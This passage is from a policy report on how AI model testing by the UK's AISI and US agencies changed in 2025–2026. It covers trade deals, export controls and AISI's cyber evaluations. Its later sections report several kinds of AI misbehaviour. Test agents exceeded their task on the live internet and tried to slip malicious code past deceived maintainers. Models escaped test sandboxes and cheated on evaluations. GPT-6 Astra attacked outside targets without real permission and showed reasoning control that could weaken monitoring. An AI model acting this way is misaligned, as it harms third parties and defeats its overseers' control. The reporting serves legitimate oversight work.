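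Other companies were also slow to publish safety information in 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. OpenAI published its report on a research tool 22 days after the tool's launch. Late or missing reports make it harder for outsiders to find out whether AISI had early access to those models, though they do not prove that it lacked access. While campaigning in 2024, Kyle had said that a Labour government would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had passed no such law by August 2025.

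### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, six days after the company accounts appeared, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. It is a memorandum of understanding covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

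Most of the AI clauses are about research and trade. The governments intended to set up joint programmes on biotechnology, medicine and fusion, share computing resources, promote "pro-innovation" policy and sell American and British chips, data centres and models abroad. One clause concerns the two institutes. According to the text in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they would pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by:

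- working towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models
- improving understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities
- exchanging staff

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, though the change of focus is easier to see than the strengthening. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the deal's clause on the partnership includes no joint test and no sharing of information between the institutes. It also gives AISI no right to see an American model before release. A week later, NIST described the institutes' continuing work in almost the same words as the clause but left out the exchange of staff.

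Like most such memoranda, the deal created no binding obligations. It committed no money, and either government could leave by giving notice, which would take effect after 180 days if the two could not agree on an end date. The deal, including its clause on measuring AI models, was to take effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, a separate trade agreement whose negotiations covered tariffs and food. The text does not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it.

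In December 2025 the US paused implementation of the technology deal, which British officials confirmed on 16 December, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The New York Times had reported that American officials were frustrated by Britain's food safety restrictions, its online safety rules and its digital services tax, a 2% charge on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax. On 17 December the British government said it wanted to resume talks promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

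None of the reported grievances was about AISI or model testing. The pause also formally left the institutes' other arrangements in place, because the deal's terms stated that it was not intended to affect existing agreements between the two governments. Neither the 2024 memorandum nor the companies' voluntary agreements with each institute depended on the new deal.

Work on the deal restarted unevenly in 2026. In February, American and British officials began discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Christy for Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that Britain was still discussing "resuming work" on the deal (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Any talks on AI and quantum computing were still "on ice" in mid-March, according to Piper's *Tech and the special relationship*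 (2026).

British ministers continued to praise the deal. In June 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, credited it with £300 billion of commercial activity across the Atlantic and proposed a similar deal with the European Union (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The £300 billion figure is almost ten times the investment companies announced alongside the deal, and Kirkwood reports that some of those pledges have since been abandoned.

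The tax dispute got worse over the summer. Washington threatened a 100% tariff, which it warned was "not a bluff", and in August the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). Despite the dispute, the two countries were due on 14 September to sign agreements on fusion regulation and a supercomputing partnership that applies AI to fusion, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

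In late October 2026, Kirkwood described the deal as only partly revived, with the tax and the online safety rules still unresolved.

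## How Washington gained a say over access to new models, April to August 2026

Model testing changed because new American models turned out to be very good at breaking into computer systems, which alarmed the White House. The trade disputes between London and Washington had not affected it. Until the spring of 2026, developers chose who could use a model before its general release. By August the Trump administration had a large say in that choice. Only one of its steps, an export control order in June, legally bound a developer.

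| Date in 2026 | Step | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with three more developers | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements |
| 2 June | Executive order on reviewing advanced models | President Trump | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |
| 9 June (reported) | Pause in CAISI's public reports | Officials including the head of ONCD | Instruction inside the government |
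| 12 June | Licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Late June | Limit on the launch of GPT-5.6 | ONCD and the White House science office | Request |
| 17 July (reported) | Government approval of early customers | White House | Voluntary, according to the White House |
| 4 August (reported) | Review to cover closed models only | White House | Voluntary framework, unpublished |

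### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Over the previous few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

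Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers obtained a comparable model. Anthropic was discussing the model's cyber abilities with American officials at the time, but nothing in its announcement suggests that the officials could veto recipients.

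The administration had spent its first year removing constraints on AI developers. Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities. By then, officials were working on an executive order about vetting new models. Some wanted the government to get first access to each model, but not the power to block its release.

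The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its Mythos users and the government. The second reason suggests that they also wanted to protect the government's use of the model. No report describes a legal order behind the objection. Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), but it is unclear whether the White House had agreed by then.

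### The May testing agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI runs.

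Nothing NIST published about the agreements gives CAISI the power to delay a launch or choose a developer's customers. The announcement also doesn't mention AISI, although in 2024 the American institute had said it would work closely with its British partners when giving companies feedback.

CAISI had little political backing to use its new access. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why. By August CAISI had no permanent director, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the department citing reports that the White House had also ousted Burns's successor, Chris Fall.

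### What the June order provides

Trump postponed the executive order in May, hours before the White House was due to announce that he had signed it, according to CyberScoop (2026). That draft gave agencies up to 90 days to test a new model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The version that Trump signed on 2 June gave them up to 30 days.

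*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review process. They had to consult ONCD, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). The text does not mention CAISI.

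The process has three stages:

1. The government tests a model's cyber abilities with a classified set of benchmarks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who will get early access.

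Under the order's text, the government's period in the second stage lasts at most 30 days, with no minimum, and ends when the developer is ready to share the model with its first outside partners. News reports often described this stage as a review in the 30 days before public release, which comes later.

The order does not mention allied governments, so it is unclear whether AISI counts as a trusted partner. If it does, a developer following the framework would give the model to American agencies first and to AISI up to 30 days later. Otherwise, the order does not cover British testing. The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits a bank or a power company better than a foreign testing institute.

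Developers take part voluntarily, but the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore kept its authority over exports and used it against Anthropic ten days later.

The order gave the NSA a larger role than CAISI, AISI's established American partner. CAISI had tested models for chemical and biological risks as well as cyber attacks, but the new process covers only cyber abilities. The NSA decides which models qualify, and CAISI contributes through its parent agency.

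### The pause in CAISI's public reports

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The newspaper named Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD, as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and told the newspaper that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

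In response to the report, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", in a letter his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's work exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

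The pause was short for Chinese models. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published a joint report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), so the two institutes were still working together that month.

It is harder to tell how much the instruction changed for American models. On NIST's list of CAISI's work, the assessments of named models published since June all concern Chinese models, but so do those from 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. CAISI was already keeping most of its findings on American models private, so outsiders may have lost access to little.

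### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. American officials, AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Department agencies had tested the model and approved it for launch, people close to the matter told the Financial Times, whose account appeared in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

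At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

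Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

**The security concern.** Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a possible jailbreak in Fable 5. They shared it with Anthropic first, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed it with American officials on the day of the order. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company found that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

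Lutnick's letter cited a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific evidence. This criticism is fair if the jailbreak was the real trigger, because the government had described it to the company only verbally.

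Some observers suspected that an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was another motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration denied a connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, linked the two disputes in a post on X.

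The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that a certain export requires a licence. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

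Lawyers also questioned whether the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers use these models remotely and never receive a copy. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought existing law was not enough. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited also applies only to particular countries, while the licence requirement covered every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

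Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same day, despite the doubts about the measure's legality. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

**Foreign users.** The order made no exception for allied governments, so by its terms AISI's staff needed a licence. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's newest models, said it was assessing the consequences for Europeans. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export controls were very poorly suited to the purpose because they shut out allies just when they were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their cyber defences. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, also arguing that it had taken the best tools away from defenders.

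On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls in a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put the number of organisations at more than 100, all American. Fable 5 remained under control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models.

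Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to an Anthropic post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Neither side explained publicly how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, so other developers could not tell what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

### The request on GPT-5.6

The request to OpenAI came from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios leads. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. The administration also thought a staggered release would let American intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model, according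 to TechSpot (2026).

The Commerce Department was also involved, although it issued no order. Altman spoke to Lutnick two days before the launch, and Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and had shared with officials which partners were taking part. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, and TechSpot described approval case by case. OpenAI's statement could mean that it only told the government the partners' names, but its complaint about the process fits the press accounts better. The company objected that this kind of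 process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners", and said the process should not become "the long-term default".

Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of an order like Anthropic's cannot fully explain why OpenAI agreed.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, noted. OpenAI had waited about two weeks after the preview launch, though no published law or rule required it to.

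### Government approval of early customers

The June restrictions each concerned particular models. On 17 July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was extending its control to future releases and deciding which companies and other bodies could use them, citing two unnamed people. The change affected Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar programme for its cybersecurity model. The companies would need government approval for their partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

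One of CNBC's sources linked this to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. The June order had directed the Treasury to form such a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order does not list deciding who may use a model among the clearinghouse's tasks. The closest provision is a separate, voluntary one under which developers and the government select trusted partners together.

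A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, according to Quartz (2026).

The denial accurately describes the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with events later that month, when Lutnick attached a list of permitted recipients to a legally binding letter and OpenAI waited for clearance before its broad launch. However, the claim that approval had become a standing rule for future models rests on anonymous sources, and no agency published such an instruction. Companies that wanted early access had trouble finding out how the system worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

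Critics objected for different reasons. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, worried about competition after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. The Center for American Progress argued that the government's steps amounted to a licensing regime that gave the president too much power over companies, and it called on Congress to act.

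The informal approval system also affects foreign testers, because a developer that has to clear its early partners with the White House has reason to ask before sending a model to anyone abroad, even if no rule requires it. No report from July mentions AISI among the recipients that needed approval. The White House raised British access directly in September.

### The August decision on closed models

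The agencies had until 1 August to design the review process that the June order called for, but the deadline passed without a public announcement. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the details, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), an AFP report in TechCentral.ie. The review would apply only to closed models, not to open ones, such as those from Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers, which anyone can download and modify.

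AFP suggested that the exemption was meant to help American companies compete with China. Trump had said the week before that he did not want restrictions to leave the country "second to China". But the exemption left a gap in security, because a developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said the United States still had no predictable process set out in law, and that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

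Recent accidents had made the question more urgent. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said the models had targeted three more companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. A review shortly before release would do little to prevent such accidents, because they can happen while the developer is still testing the model.

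The American review's coverage of closed models affected Britain more than its exemption for open ones, because AISI needs the developer's cooperation to study a closed model without its safeguards, whereas it can download an open model as soon as it is released.

The administration refused to publish the framework, a decision the Center for American Progress criticised. Without the text, outsiders could not check whether the rules counted a foreign government's testers as trusted partners, or whether developers had to wait for the American review to finish before sending those testers a model.

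## What British testers found in 2026

AISI kept testing new American models in 2026 while the US government gained more control over who could use them. It published results on how far the models could get in an attack on a computer network, whether they stayed within the limits of a task, and how easily people could follow their reasoning.

| Model | Test | Access before release | Results published |
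|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 32-step network attack | Yes | April |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The same attack and a second range | Model still limited to selected organisations | 13 May |
| GPT-5.5 | 32-step network attack | Not stated with the May results | About the start of May |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated misbehaviour and monitoring of its reasoning | Yes | 3 September by OpenAI, 28 September by AISI |
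| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy range | Not stated; results followed both launches | 1 December |

### Mythos Preview

AISI calls its 32-step range The Last Ones. It built the range because capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. The range simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to explore it, then take it over completely.

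Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial systems.

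Each attempt on the ranges was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI later put the cost of a run of that length at about $85 for Opus 4.6, which is much less than 20 hours of a skilled person's time would cost.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks because it has no defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

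AISI later described this work as pre-deployment testing. Anthropic had already restricted the model when AISI published its results, and AISI reported no changes the company made in response. The test was still useful as an independent check on a company's alarming description of its own product. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the test offered some balance between people who dismissed Mythos as marketing and people who saw a major shift.

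Anthropic then gave AISI a later version of the same model. On 13 May AISI reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts is a small sample, and luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the model had improved. A tester who had examined Mythos Preview only in April would have underestimated what it could do a month later.

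### GPT-5.5 and the pace of improvement

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the same result, so limiting access to that model had kept this level of ability out of general use for only a few weeks. AISI did not report any change to GPT-5.5 as a result of the test.

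The same post estimated how fast models were improving. AISI estimates how long each of a set of narrower cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

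These estimates become unreliable for the strongest models because AISI was running out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. AISI could tell that the models had reached the top of its scale, but not how far they exceeded it.

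In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which was another reason for caution about success rates.

That month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested by then, matched Opus 4.6 on the narrower tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

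This gap is a practical reason to test closed models early. A closed model's capabilities today roughly indicate what attackers may be able to do with an open one within the year. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on warnings to businesses. If the gap is four to seven months, a 30-day delay in British testing uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time available to prepare. The loss would be smaller if American officials or the developer shared their own findings during those 30 days.

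### The incident in AISI's own tests

In August AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Between 25 and 28 July it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond its task on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and set out to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

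GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with such actions were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. This apparently high rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

AISI's own choices contributed to the agent's misbehaviour. Mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agent to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. These mistakes do not fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some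 runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

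Both models had already been released in some form, so AISI did not need early access to find this behaviour. It did need access with the cyber filters off, which ordinary customers do not have. AISI could therefore still make a discovery like this one if it were unable to start testing before launch, provided the developer eventually gave it the same access.

AISI said it was investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts, after reviewing four incidents in its own cyber evaluations. In those incidents, an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet while telling it that it was in a simulation. On 23 October, AISI published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

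AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and checks that each task had a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Its December results include GPT-6.2 Astra, so it was running cyber ranges again that autumn.

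### GPT-6 Astra before its launch

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. AISI had designed a new evaluation based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software, as Mythos 5 had tried to do in July. The new evaluation was entirely simulated, with other language models generating the responses to Astra's actions, and Astra could not reach any real network.

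AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside targets to complete a task. It gave the model a difficult cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident.

Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra usually considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning, and it often tried to ask the user for permission. Sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including some it had recognised as automated.

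The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI was running further experiments on this. It noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

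AISI's findings about Astra were less reassuring than OpenAI's. OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it kept more closely to what its users and developers intended. When both models redid 54,218 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. On 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be right, because a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse when it is stuck on a hard security problem.

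AISI also ran its existing tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage by Astra, which rarely refused to help with the research.

A separate group of tests concerned the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch bad behaviour. This becomes harder if a model can solve problems without writing anything down or can control what its reasoning reveals. AISI found that Astra had improved at both:

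- Without any written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes.
- When told to follow a rule about how it wrote its reasoning, Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Its control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning.
- Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases whose meaning was unclear, though AISI could generally follow it.

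OpenAI's own tests showed a difference in the same direction. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra followed such rules 61% of the time and Sol 16%. OpenAI also cited AISI's mathematics result when it discussed why the trend was worrying.

AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra could do so. AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent. The mathematics figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

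AISI had intended to monitor its cyber tests using the summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI gives users. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

OpenAI released the model the day it published these findings, and its account of AISI's work does not mention any changes made as a result. OpenAI did extend its misbehaviour monitoring to customers' use of Astra, but based that system on the one it already used internally.

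AISI was one of several outside testers of Astra. Irregular, a private security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence either way. Without AISI, OpenAI would still have had independent testing, but the British government would have had no team of its own able to examine the model before launch and brief the security agencies. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release, so the government had no early assessment of that model from its own team.

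### Zero Energy

By the autumn, The Last Ones, which has a deliberately built-in attack route, had become too easy for the strongest models. For Zero Energy, AISI instead designed a company network as a careful security team might, working out the likely threats and reviewing the design for weaknesses.

On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its most difficult hacking range. Kovacs (2026), in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round*, emphasised how quickly the range was solved. AISI had also used "solve" for models that finished The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts, so the word does not imply reliable success.

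The result was stronger evidence than another high score on a public benchmark, because a new private network with no planted route is harder to beat through memory alone. In September OpenAI had reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The company warned that the score might be inflated, because in one task Astra had failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different past flaw.

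Zero Energy's results were less surprising to OpenAI, which had already placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk in September, after the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. AISI's external test supported that judgement three months later. Both models had launched by then, so the published results came too late to inform the decision to release them. No change by OpenAI had been reported by 5 December.

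### How the American results compare

CAISI publishes little about American models, so most of its public findings concern Chinese ones. It found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but still trailed the leading American models. The closest public comparison with AISI's work is the two institutes' joint July report on Kimi K3.

They published it a week after Kimi K3's release and four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for letting anyone download the model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished the range once in ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, released in February, which fits AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months.

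On ExploitBench, which the institutes also used, the leading models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra, but it counted the best of five attempts at each task, so the results are not directly comparable.

The joint report gave the American results mainly as group averages and did not name the models behind the 28.5 steps. It did say that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Only AISI's own reports showed how particular American models had performed on the range. If AISI receives a model late, the public may therefore wait longer for a government account of what it can do, even when CAISI has already tested it.

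## The September 2026 request and what the companies did

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. Twenty-three days later, Politico reported a White House request that might explain why. Company documents and on-the-record statements from officials establish what happened that month with the two most important models, but almost everything known about the request comes from anonymous sources.

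### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public that day and limited direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations, according to its *System Card* (2026). The launch announcement was more restrictive, offering Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted by Stan. Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to reach "a broader set of domestic and international partners".

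tbreak, a technology site that covers the United Arab Emirates, reported this wording on 2 September. Anthropic therefore did not add it later to answer criticism, and the US government already had some part in deciding who could use the model when it launched.

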